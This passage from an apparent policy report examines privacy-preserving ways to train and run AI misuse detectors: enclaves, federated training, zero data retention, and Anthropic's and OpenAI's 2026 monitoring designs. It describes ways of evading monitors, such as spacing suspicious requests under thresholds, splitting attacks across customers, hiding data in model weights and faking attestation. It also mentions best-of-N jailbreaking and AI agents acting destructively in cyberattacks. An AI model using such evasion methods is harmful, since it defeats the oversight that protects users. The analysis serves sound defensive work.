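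The last step is key release. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes keeping the data encrypted until a key service has checked the attestation report against the data owner's policy, which might require one approved version of the program and up-to-date firmware. If the report meets the policy, the service encrypts the decryption key so that only this enclave can open it. The draft covers running finished models, but the same steps would work for training.

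### Training a detector in an enclave

Suppose two chatbot companies want to train a stalking detector on both companies' flagged conversations without showing them to each other. They could do it like this:

1. Each company labels its conversations, encrypts them and keeps the key.
2. The companies write a training program together, trying it out on invented conversations in the same format. They agree on exactly what it may output.
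3. One company rents an enclave and starts the program. Both check the attestation report.
4. Each company's key service releases its key to the enclave.
5. The program decrypts the conversations, trains the detector, and tests it on examples it has held back.
6. It exports the detector's weights and the agreed statistics, deletes the data and shuts down.

The companies have to label the conversations beforehand because nobody can read them in the enclave. As with training at child-protection hotlines, an engineer can't read a wrongly flagged conversation to see what went wrong. The program could count errors by category, but the engineer would learn that the detector had mistaken people serving court papers for stalkers only if somebody had thought of that category in advance.

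An enclave is much less useful to a provider that trains only on its own users' conversations, since the provider already has the originals. It can stop engineers from browsing the training set, but only if the provider protects the copies outside the enclave equally well.

### Where information can still leak

The exported weights can still retain traces of the training conversations. If the training program limits these traces with differential privacy, attestation lets an outsider confirm that it adds the required noise. Statistics and logs need the same care because they can also reveal conversations. For example, a log might print the ten conversations on which the detector made its worst mistakes.

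The approved program could also be malicious, because a reviewer might miss code that hides text in the last digits of the weights. Reviewing is harder if a company wants to keep part of its code secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting companies keep that part secret if software can verify that it calls only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. That blocks direct transmission, but it wouldn't stop code that hides text in a permitted output.

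Finally, the hardware's security can fail. Trask and colleagues say the guarantee depends on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not colluding, and on the chip's secrets staying secret. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that the second condition can be broken. Their attack, called TEE.fail, used a device made from less than $1,000 of parts to spy on the connection between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered keys that Intel's chips use for attestation. An attacker with these keys can fake an attestation report. The attack requires physical access to the server, so an enclave offers less assurance when it is meant to keep out the organisation that owns the building where the server is kept.

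### Enclave pilots in AI evaluation

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran a first pilot of secure enclaves for AI evaluation in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a test of GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a biology dataset. The test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation. The team also warned that in larger clusters, the timing of messages between chips could reveal information about a model.

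Unlike the 2024 pilot, two later pilots had real secrets to protect. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced them in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI, an evaluation institute, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished prompts from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, covering subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model on its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers.

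The technical report by Trask and colleagues describes the AVERI test, which ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip. It omits the model's scores and the number of prompts but discloses the test's weaknesses. Google's model used proprietary code that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI agreed to a test that didn't let it inspect everything. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI therefore had to trust Google for part of the code, the cloud and the verification, even though Google wasn't supposed to see the prompts.

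All these pilots ran finished models on test questions, and none trained a misuse detector on private conversations. They show that two organisations can agree on a computation and run it, but they provide little evidence about the repeated training and correction that a detector needs.

Both technical reports put the slowdown from enclave computing at less than 5%, citing earlier work. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave computing, reports that the think tank Pour Demain measured a slowdown of 33–38% for tools that inspect a model's internal activations. The higher figure may be more relevant to detectors like Anthropic's linear probes, which also read activations.

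Developing the software and getting approvals may cost more than the computing. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* records a grant of $10,943,400 over two years for OpenMined's work on enclave evaluations of leading models. The grant funds a programme, so it doesn't show what one evaluation costs.

### Controlled research rooms

For work that requires reading and judgement, a controlled room or server is more practical. Approved researchers use managed computers that let them read the data but not copy them, and staff check the results before releasing them. Researchers can find out why a detector misses someone who is stalking a former partner, but they may also remember the former partner's name.

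Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already provides for something similar. Vetted researchers can request data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, and the regulator can require them to work in a secure environment. The access is only for research into those risks and the measures against them, so a researcher might use it to study how well a detector works, but a company couldn't use it to train its own product.

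OpenAI's new programme of embedded assessments shows how outsiders might work inside an AI company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. They will mainly study whether OpenAI's models are aligned and how well the company monitors them. The programme's working conditions are a useful model for research on users' conversations, although it wasn't designed for that purpose.

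Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms for its six weeks on site, starting in early December:

- OpenAI approves each member of staff and provides the devices, workspace and computing power. It doesn't pay Transluce.
- Transluce can use a handful of models, including their raw reasoning, and can read selected internal evaluations and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs.
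- It can request more access, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. An independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings.
- Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to that committee.

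Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's disclosure terms, which don't let OpenAI request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

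Critics say the access is too narrow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of this, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. GovAI's paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, had recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

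Narrower access would often be an advantage for research on flagged conversations, since an outsider studying stalking requests doesn't need to see every conversation. But the publication rules would need to change. OpenAI can request redactions to protect its confidential information, but another rule would be needed to keep details about users and the former partner out of the report, even if OpenAI doesn't object to publishing them. The rule about internal-only models would also be a problem if a provider applied it to unreleased detectors, because outsiders could then find a serious flaw and be unable to publish it.

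### Federated training

In federated training, participants train a shared detector without moving their data. Each participant receives the current detector, trains it on its own conversations, and returns the changed weights to a central server. The server averages the weights, giving more influence to participants with more data, and sends out the new version for another round. If one company has 3,000 conversations and arrives at 0.2 for a particular weight, while another has 1,000 and arrives at 0.6, the new weight is 0.3.

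The returned weights can reveal the data. Zhu, Liu and Han showed in 2019 that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training examples from a single update. The risk is greatest when a participant has few examples, as with a rare kind of attack. The participants can encrypt their updates so that the server learns only the total. But with only two participants, each can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's, so they would still need differential privacy or more participants.

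Federated training also works badly if participants label their data differently. One company might label every request for a private address as stalking, and another only if the user mentions a threat. The averaged detector would mix the two policies, and nobody could compare the conversations to find the cause. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), a paper on federated research between medical centres, notes that OpenMined's PySyft software lets data owners approve computations without revealing their raw data but doesn't harmonise their datasets. It also finds that results lose their connection to the code that produced them, which would make it harder for a provider to prove how it trained a detector.

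| Design | Who can read the conversations | Main way information gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | Nobody, if the code and hardware are sound | Exported weights and statistics |
| Controlled room | Approved researchers | Publications and researchers' memories |
| Federated training | Each participant's own staff | The updates that participants return |

### Europol's stored data and research projects

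Secure storage doesn't justify keeping data, as a dispute over Europol, the EU's police agency, shows. Europol receives large datasets from national police forces and is supposed to sort the people in them into categories such as suspects, witnesses and victims. Riehle (2022), in *EDPS Orders Erasure of Personal Data Not Categorised by Europol*, explains that Europol didn't sort some datasets this way, mainly because of their size.

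The EDPS, which supervises Europol, reprimanded the agency for this in September 2020. In January 2022, it found that Europol still hadn't done what it asked and ordered the agency to delete data on people with no established link to crime (EDPS, 2022). According to Digital Watch's *EDPS orders Europol to erase personal data not related to crime*, Europol had to sort new data within six months or delete them, and had a year to deal with the data it already held. A provider that stores millions of unreviewed conversations in case they later help a detector would have a similar problem, however well it encrypts them.

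Regulation 2022/991 changed Europol's rules that June. The agency now has 18 months to sort such data, or up to three years in justified cases, and transitional provisions cover data it already held. The EDPS asked the EU's General Court to annul those provisions, arguing that they retroactively legalised the earlier practice. The court dismissed the case as inadmissible in 2023, without deciding whether the provisions were lawful.

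The same regulation added Article 33a, which lets Europol use personal data in research and innovation projects, including to train algorithms. Its conditions are strict:

- Europol's executive director must authorise each project after consulting the agency's data protection and fundamental rights officers. The assessment must cover the risk of bias in the training data.
- Europol must inform the EDPS before the project starts.
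- It must copy the data temporarily to a separate, isolated and protected environment, which only specifically authorised staff can use.
- It can't transfer the data elsewhere or use the processing to take decisions about the people in them.
- It must delete the data when the project or the retention period ends, and keep a detailed account of how it trained and tested the algorithms.

These conditions, several of which closely resemble those for the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes, would be a good starting point for a law on misuse detectors, except for the way projects are approved. Europol's own director authorises them, and Article 33a only requires the agency to inform the EDPS, although it may have to consult the EDPS formally if the processing is especially risky. A private provider would have an even stronger interest in approving its own projects, so an outside body should probably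 approve them. Under current law, a provider can't rely on Article 33a even if it follows the conditions.

### What isolation settles in law

Isolation helps most as a safeguard in the compatibility test. If the provider trains its stalking detector in an enclave, nobody needs to read the former-partner conversation again, and an outsider can verify this. The same evidence counts for the provider in the legitimate-interest balancing test. It also helps the provider show that it meets the GDPR's security requirements and that it deleted the enclave's copy when it said it would.

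An enclave can also partly enforce a stated purpose. If the key service releases the conversations only to the program that trains the stalking detector, an engineer can't use that copy to train the next general-purpose model, because that training program has a different hash. But if the provider can change the key service's policy on its own, it can later approve the other program. The limit is much stronger if an outside auditor has to approve policy changes, or if a business customer holds the key to its own monitoring logs. Even then, the policy doesn't restrict what the provider does with the finished detector.

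Using data in an enclave still counts as processing, so the provider needs a lawful basis and, for the former partner's medical details, an Article 9 exception. No Article 9 exception applies merely because nobody looks at the data. The same rules apply to federated training, because each participant uses its own users' data to train a detector.

The encrypted conversations aren't anonymous for the provider, because it can obtain the key. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, they probably aren't anonymous for a cloud company working for the provider either, even if that company can't read them. The provider should therefore treat the cloud company as its processor.

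## Detecting misuse across conversations under zero data retention

Enclaves and controlled rooms protect conversations that a provider has kept, but many business customers don't want it to keep any. Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider does not keep a customer's prompts or the model's replies after processing them. This leaves almost nothing to reuse, so the purpose limitation problem largely disappears, but the provider also can't compare today's request with last week's. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took different positions on whether this was acceptable for their strongest models.

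Zero data retention (ZDR) has always allowed providers to keep some data. Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results for customers with a ZDR agreement, and it can store their content when needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. OpenAI logs business customers' prompts and replies for up to 30 days by default to look for abuse, but excludes those of customers it has approved for ZDR.

### Why some misuse shows only across many requests

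Some attacks consist of requests that each look harmless. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes questions that each resemble ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. A detector that scores each request and then discards it can't distinguish the three-hundredth variation from a first attempt.

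Suppose a weak sign of misuse, such as a question about getting past a login page, appears in 2% of an ordinary user's requests and 20% of an attacker's. If the provider judges each request alone, it wrongly flags one in 50 ordinary requests and misses four in five of the attacker's. Over 100 requests, however, the sign appears about twice for an ordinary user and about 20 times for an attacker, so the provider could flag only accounts where it appears at least ten times.

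If p is the chance that a request triggers the signal, and requests are independent, the chance of reaching ten is:

P(at least 10 signals in 100) = Σ (from k = 10 to 100) C(100, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(100 − k)

This is about 0.0034%, or one in 29,000, for an ordinary user and 99.8% for an attacker. The table applies these figures to 100,000 accounts that send 100 requests each. Ten of the accounts belong to attackers.

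| Method | Attackers' activity flagged | Innocent activity flagged | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every request with a signal | 200 of 1,000 requests | about 200,000 requests | 0.1% |
| Flag accounts with ten signals | about 10 of 10 accounts | about 3 accounts | about 75% |
| The same, if 100 innocent users work in security | about 10 of 10 accounts | about 103 accounts | about 9% |

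The second row depends on the independence assumption, which means that among ordinary users, and likewise among attackers, one signal doesn't make the next more or less likely. Real users don't fit this assumption. For example, a security engineer who tests login pages could trigger the signal as often as an attacker. In the last row, only one innocent user in 1,000 does such work, yet these users account for most of the alarms. Counting signals can't separate them from the attackers, so somebody has to find out what they were doing.

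Attackers can also adapt by hiding each suspicious request among nine ordinary ones. They would then average fewer than four signals in 100 requests and rarely reach ten.

The provider can count signals without storing any text by keeping a running total for each account. But it needs to store text, or something derived from it, to detect that two requests are near-copies or that a question in one conversation completes a question in another. It would also need the text to apply a new detector to old requests.

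### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, including for customers with zero data retention agreements. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Customers who refused retention had to stay with other Claude models. Consumer conversations were unaffected because Anthropic already kept them.

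Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that Covered Models are much more capable and that some attacks become visible only across multiple requests, such as best-of-N jailbreaking, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. In September, Anthropic added stolen credentials to these examples. Someone using a stolen account looks like a legitimate employee until the provider notices the account behaving abnormally.

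Anthropic also restricted access to the stored conversations, which none of its staff can read by default. A small set of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and see records of access. For customers who use the models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the retained data stay with those companies.

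Anthropic can keep the data for more than 30 days. It deletes them automatically after that unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes 30 days as a minimum. Anthropic's terms for business customers allow it to keep flagged content for up to two years, so an innocent conversation flagged by mistake can stay in storage for much longer than 30 days.

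### OpenAI's preview and Anthropic's reply

OpenAI responded on 19 August with a preview of Private Safety Processing (PSP). In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI agreed that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. But it noted that "some recent frontier-model deployments" had required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content, and that many organisations couldn't reconcile this with their obligations. OpenAI didn't name Anthropic, but Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) explicitly compared the two companies.

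Under PSP, the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, and OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against the customer, but its staff don't see the content even after a flag. A customer who appeals can choose to send OpenAI the relevant conversations. OpenAI also described an alternative in which it stores the content, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

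On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which similarly lets customers keep the monitored data in their own cloud accounts instead of with Anthropic. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the change to pushback from businesses. The headline is a little too strong because, as The Stack points out, customers using EFS must still store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor.

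The customers had good reasons to object. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many work under rules on who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, so whoever reviews a flag often has to be one of the company's own staff, with the right training and clearance. A company that lets another vendor hold its data may also have to notify all its own customers and update its contracts.

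Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, worked on the design with Anthropic. The center's president, Scott DePasquale, said they had defined "who holds the data, who holds the keys" and when a human may look, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The many approving customer statements in Anthropic's announcement are good evidence that confidentiality was an obstacle to using the models, but they don't show that the monitoring works, since most came from companies that had not yet used it.

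Providers also have reasons for concern. Anthropic reported "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" in the preceding months, ranging from fraud to cyberattacks in which agents acted destructively on their own. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A detector that retains nothing from earlier requests would struggle to identify such an operation as a whole. But the case doesn't show that the provider has to hold the text itself.

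### What the companies had delivered by December

EFS reached customers in late November. On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that businesses could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The next day, Europa Press (2026) reported in *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* that Anthropic had set up the system for its first customers. The public beta is available to eligible organisations through Anthropic's, Amazon's and Google's platforms, and support for Microsoft's is still to come.

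When EFS finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can retrieve from its storage or load into its existing monitoring software. The case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look up the conversations in its own records. Pogorelec reports that staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't review the conversations, and that the data aren't used to train models or classifiers.

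Anthropic let eligible customers use its Fable models with ZDR for their own internal applications while they waited for EFS. It can change or withdraw this arrangement, including in response to misuse. Its usage policy and real-time classifiers still apply.

OpenAI had planned to start rolling out PSP in September and publish a technical white paper. Its current documentation refers to the white paper and lists "ZDR with Private Safety Processing" as an option for customers who set up their own storage and meet further requirements. Like ordinary ZDR, this option excludes some features, such as file storage, fine-tuning and batch processing. Neither OpenAI's preview nor Anthropic's announcement includes a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

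Some of the engineering is still unsettled. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, describes such systems as an open area of exploration. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* lists challenges including appeals, incidents, software updates and deciding which parts of the system to trust.

### How the designs compare

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic's EFS | OpenAI's ZDR with PSP |
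|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content sits | With Anthropic or the cloud platform | In the customer's cloud account | In storage the customer controls |
| Who holds the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
| What the provider's staff learn | The content of some flagged conversations | No content; Anthropic does not specify which alert details it receives | The alert's category and severity |
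| Who reviews alerts | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, though OpenAI decides on enforcement |
| What remains stored | Prompts and replies for at least 30 days | Prompts and replies for a "rolling window" | Content with the customer, alerts with OpenAI |
| Main exceptions | Flagged content and legal duties | None in the announcement, though legal duties still apply | Suspected child abuse images and "Safety Retention" |

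EFS consists of three separate options: customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. The table assumes a customer chooses all three. If the customer leaves out fully automated review, Anthropic's staff might still be able to read flagged conversations.

A customer who holds the encryption keys can cut off the provider's access to conversations. Until then, the provider's software can read them, because it has to decrypt them to scan them. To verify that only an approved program reads the text, the customer would need something like an attested enclave.

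OpenAI makes an exception to zero data retention for suspected child sexual abuse material. It scans uploaded images and files for this material and keeps any suspected image for manual review, so a reviewer can catch a false alarm before OpenAI makes the report that US law requires. OpenAI can't check other kinds of alert this way unless the customer shares the content.

Under Safety Retention, OpenAI can withdraw ZDR for particular models and customers if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it. OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing. This is fair to a bank whose employee is under suspicion, because the bank can decide whether to keep using the model. But if the customer is the attacker, the notice warns them before OpenAI can start collecting evidence.

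Under a third arrangement, Private Retention, OpenAI can require some customers' content to be stored in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, so this isn't zero retention. No person may review the logs unless the law requires it. For at least some services, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated checks.

### When the provider gets an alert without the content

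Under these designs, OpenAI's staff don't see flagged content unless the customer shares it, and Anthropic doesn't train classifiers on EFS data. OpenAI also makes ZDR customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. Neither company has published a comparison of detectors with and without access to content, so any estimate of how much these limits weaken detection is an inference.

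The provider most immediately loses the ability to check its own false alarms. Anthropic acknowledges that human review is still useful for telling real misuse from false alarms. The customer's staff may do this better in individual cases, since a bank knows whether it hired someone to test its login page. But a single customer can't easily judge how good the detector is. In the worked example, a company with 1,000 ordinary users would get about one false alarm in every 29 batches, where a batch is 100 requests from each user. If each batch took a month, the company would see one false alarm in more than two years.

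The provider could ask customers to report whether each alert was correct, without sending the conversation, and use the answers to estimate the share of alerts that are false. The answers wouldn't explain the mistakes, and some would be unreliable. For example, a company may prefer not to tell the provider that an employee tried to hack a competitor.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, argues that ZDR moves the burden of investigation to the customer. Anthropic, he says, wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. He thinks the design is feasible but verification is the hard part, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He was discussing OpenAI's preview, before Anthropic announced EFS, but his points apply to both. A customer that wants to contest an enforcement decision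 has to find the relevant conversations, understand them, and probably show some of them to OpenAI. A ten-person software company might not have a security team to do this, as a large bank does.

The provider also loses examples for retraining. The security engineers' conversations in the worked example are near misses that a detector needs to learn from, but under EFS they never enter a training set. Consumers' flagged conversations may not make up for the loss, because business prompts tend to be longer. A customer could instead send the provider a description of the mistake, or a version of the conversation rewritten with invented names and systems. As with Sangfor's updates, a few dozen examples might be enough.

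Missed attacks are harder to learn from because nobody receives an alert. Customer-held storage is better for this than discarding everything, because an improved version of the provider's detector could in principle scan whatever the customer still holds, although neither announcement promises this.

The most serious loss is probably the ability to link attacks across customers. Suppose an attacker with stolen credentials from five companies sends 20 requests through each. The 100 requests together would almost certainly reach the threshold of ten signals, but each company's traffic would contain about four, and the chance that any one company's reached ten would be about 1%.

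The companies could lower the threshold to five signals in 20 requests, which would wrongly flag about the same share of ordinary users in each batch. Each company would then have a 37% chance of detecting its part of the attack. At least one of the five would probably detect its part, but on average about three would miss theirs, and a company that did detect its part might not know that the others were affected.

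A provider with access to the content could compare the five sets of requests and find the same malicious code in each. With only a category and severity, it might see "cyberattack, high" from two customers and be unable to tell whether the cases are related. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks that PSP should address, but doesn't explain in the preview whether "related interactions" can belong to different customers. For EFS on Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform, the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stay in its environment, so an attacker who uses several platforms could be harder to trace.

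Providers could reduce this loss by sharing narrow technical details, such as the address of a server used in an attack, instead of whole conversations. Customers could agree in advance which details an alert may contain. Such details can still be personal data, but they reveal much less about the customer's business and people uninvolved in the attack.

### Storage limitation and necessity

Detecting patterns across requests is a clear purpose, and it requires keeping some information between requests. Under the storage limitation and necessity rules, the provider or its customer must justify what it keeps, for how long, and where.

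Anthropic's ordinary ZDR terms make keeping conversations harder to justify. If the company already keeps classifier results, it can count signals without storing any text. To justify keeping the conversations too, it would have to show that comparing them catches attacks that counting misses. Best-of-N jailbreaking is a plausible example, though a provider might be able to recognise near-copies from fingerprints of the prompts. Classifier results are less revealing than conversations, but they are also personal data if they relate to an identifiable user.

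On its support pages, Anthropic explains why it needs to keep data for a period but not why that period should be 30 days. An attacker who sends three or four requests a day reaches 100 in about a month, while one who sends a single request a day takes more than three months. By keeping data longer, a provider would catch slower attackers but also hold many more innocent conversations. It could measure this trade-off by recording how many confirmed cases it would have missed with seven, 14 or 30 days of data. If two weeks of data were enough to detect nearly all of them, keeping data for longer would be hard to justify.

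Anthropic advertises EFS as combining the privacy of ZDR with "state-of-the-art safeguards", which weakens the case for keeping the data with Anthropic. A regulator applying the necessity test could reasonably ask why Anthropic would still need its own copy of the data from customers who can use EFS. The temporary ZDR arrangement raises a similar question, because Anthropic allowed some customers to use Fable for months with neither safeguard. Anthropic could answer that it had chosen lower-risk customers and uses, and that its ability to withdraw the arrangement was itself a safeguard. It could also argue that it needs content to link attacks across customers, but it would have to produce evidence that this prevents serious harm.

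If a dating app uses EFS, the conversation about the former partner is still retained, but in the app's cloud account instead of Anthropic's. Fewer companies hold her medical details, and the provider can't reuse them to train a detector. But before 2026, an app with ZDR didn't have to keep a copy for its provider's monitoring. CBINEWS reports that Gartner analyst Apeksha Kaushik thinks systems like EFS may help organisations comply with the GDPR, depending on how they implement them and what regulators advise.

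As the controller, the app has to justify storing the conversation, explain the monitoring to its users and decide when to delete the copy. The Stack reported that EFS customers could follow their own retention policies, while Anthropic describes only a rolling window of unspecified length. The app should find out how much history the monitoring needs before setting a deletion date. If the former partner asks the app to erase her details, it has to search the monitoring store as well as its own chat records.

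## Later uses of a trained detector and its alerts

Deleting a conversation does not delete a detector trained on it. The purpose limitation rule covers only personal data, and a trained detector may contain none. If it contains none, its owner could sell it or use it for a new purpose without applying the compatibility test. A detector trained to recognise suicidal users, so that a chatbot can offer them help, could also score job applicants' cover letters or insurance customers' emails.

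A detector's alerts are personal data because each one concerns a user, so purpose limitation applies to them. A provider may still want to use them for a new purpose, such as a report to the police.

### The gap between training and use

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe a similar case in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*. Hospital researchers train a model to predict depression and anxiety from voice recordings that patients volunteered to improve psychiatric care. An insurance company then buys the model and runs it on calls to its hotline. Alternatively, the company obtains the anonymised recordings and trains its own model. If the model and the recordings really are anonymous, the GDPR restricts neither transfer.

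The GDPR applies again once the insurer scores a particular caller. The score is health data, so the insurer also needs an Article 9 exception. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier doubt that this is enough protection. Applicants who refuse consent may not get insurance, and the insurer could use the prediction in a larger risk model without storing or displaying it. A regulator could decide that consent given under such pressure isn't free, but somebody would first have to discover what the insurer was doing.

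### Purpose limitation for models

Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Ruschemeier, a legal scholar, propose extending purpose limitation to trained models. A developer would have to state a model's purpose in advance, and it would have to match the purpose for which the training data was collected. The limit would also bind anyone who bought or modified the model. Anyone who trained a model on an existing dataset, even an anonymous one, would have to trace and prove the dataset's original purpose.

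| | Present GDPR rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Personal data | Trained models and their training data, even if anonymous |
| Deadline for stating the purpose | Collection of the data | Before the model's development, for its whole life cycle |
| Whom it mainly protects | The people in the data | Also anyone the model might score |
| Supervisor | Data-protection authorities | Possibly an authority under the DSA or the AI Act |

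Developers would register a model with the supervisor if it allowed high-risk secondary uses, even if its main purpose was harmless. According to a University of Oxford summary, the pair's later plans would link the rule to the AI Act's database and create a tiered system to register, monitor and, where necessary, restrict purposes.

It isn't entirely clear how strict the rule would be. One of the paper's definitions allows a model to serve only the purposes for which its training data were collected. Elsewhere the paper requires only compatible purposes, as does *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024), a German version of their argument. Under the strict definition, a provider that had collected conversations only to answer users couldn't train a misuse detector on them at all. Under the looser one, the provider would again have to argue that the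 purposes were compatible, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier criticise the GDPR's compatibility criteria as insubstantial, partly because companies apply the criteria to themselves.

The proposal would also depend on how a provider worded the purpose. If a detector's stated purpose is "recognising signs of self-harm", screening job applicants arguably fits, because the employer is looking for the same signs. If the purpose is "recognising users at risk of suicide so that the chatbot can offer help", screening clearly doesn't fit, but another company could still use the detector to offer help through its own chatbot. A useful statement of purpose would therefore have to cover what happens after an alert as well as what the detector looks for.

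Detectors trained on generated examples are harder to fit into the scheme. Nobody collected the examples from people, so the only purpose to enforce is the one the developer wrote down. An employer who can't buy a self-harm detector could instead download OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies whatever policy the user writes, and give it a policy describing signs of depression.

### Openly released detectors

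Once a developer publishes a detector's weights, it can't withdraw the copies and usually doesn't know who has them. A legal limit on purpose would still bind the people who downloaded the weights, but a supervisor would have to find each of them. The developer would effectively have to decide before release whether the likely misuse was serious enough to keep the weights private.

That decision has drawbacks either way. Small companies can protect their users with a free self-harm detector that they couldn't afford to build, and outside researchers can test it for bias. A licence that permits only safety uses would be a compromise, though the re-uploaded LMSYS dataset shows how easily people ignore such terms.

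A more general objection is that purpose limitation is incompatible with big data, because data mining is supposed to produce unexpected findings. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier say most contributions to the debate on big data take this view. They reply that their rule would control what people do with a finished model, and would help research by assuring volunteers that nobody will use the results against them or others. This is convincing for hospital patients who choose to take part in a study, but less so for chatbot users, most of whom didn't volunteer. It also doesn't help a developer who finds a valuable new use outside the original purpose.

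### The AI Act's "intended purpose"

Many duties under the AI Act already depend on a system's intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as set out in the provider's instructions, marketing and technical documentation.

Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a high-risk provider. High-risk uses include evaluating job applicants, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, an employer that repurposed a self-harm detector to evaluate job applicants would have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. The claim on the project's website, also titled *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, that the Act doesn't treat secondary use as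 a risk factor is therefore a little too strong.

But the Act regulates this reuse rather than forbidding it. The employer may use the detector for a purpose unrelated to why people shared their data, as long as it complies with the Act. A landlord's use of the detector to screen tenants would probably fall outside the high-risk list. The Act controls the most obvious harmful uses of a detector, while Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to stop the detector from reaching users like these.

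### From enforcing rules to telling the police

A provider normally creates an alert to enforce its terms of use. Telling the police is a further purpose, with much heavier consequences for the user than a ban. In the EU, services covered by the DSA's duty to report threats to life could rely on that duty as a lawful basis for telling the police, but a general wish to help fight crime probably wouldn't be enough.

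Under the procedure OpenAI described in April 2026, reviewers can dismiss a flag, ban the user or escalate the case. A limited number of cases go to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

The user's request for the former partner's address would probably not meet that standard on its own. If reviewers also found messages about waiting outside her home, they might reasonably decide otherwise. Patterns over time make a detector more accurate, but they also give the police a more detailed record.

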